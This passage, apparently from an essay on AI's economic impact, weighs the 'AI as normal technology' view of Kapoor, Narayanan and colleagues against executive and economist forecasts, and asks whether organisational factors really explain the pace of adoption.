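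Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. Narayanan and Kapoor made the longer argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. This position explains the past four years best. Companies everywhere had access to the same models, yet programmers changed how they worked and finance departments mostly didn't. It also allows for rapid progress in the models, which the sceptics of 2025 did not expect. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

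Sonnenfeld himself has moved close to this view. In *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem* (Henriques 2026), he, Henriques and David Siegel contrast the forecasts of chief executives with those of economists. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan expects AI to spread far faster than electricity or the internet did, while Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects the boost to growth from building data centres to peak by early 2027, before the productivity gains arrive. They think the executives are right that AI will pay off, but that it will take as long as the economists expect.

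The problem with Kapoor and colleagues' explanation that "organisations set the pace" is that it fits almost any pace. Uber's engineers took up AI coding tools within months, while American factories took decades to adopt electric motors. To cover both cases, the explanation needs a way to predict whether payroll will change in months or decades. AI might also remove some of the obstacles by moving data, writing tests and training staff. A company founded in 2027 will have no old software to replace or habits to change, so it can choose AI products from the start while its older competitors are still reorganising.
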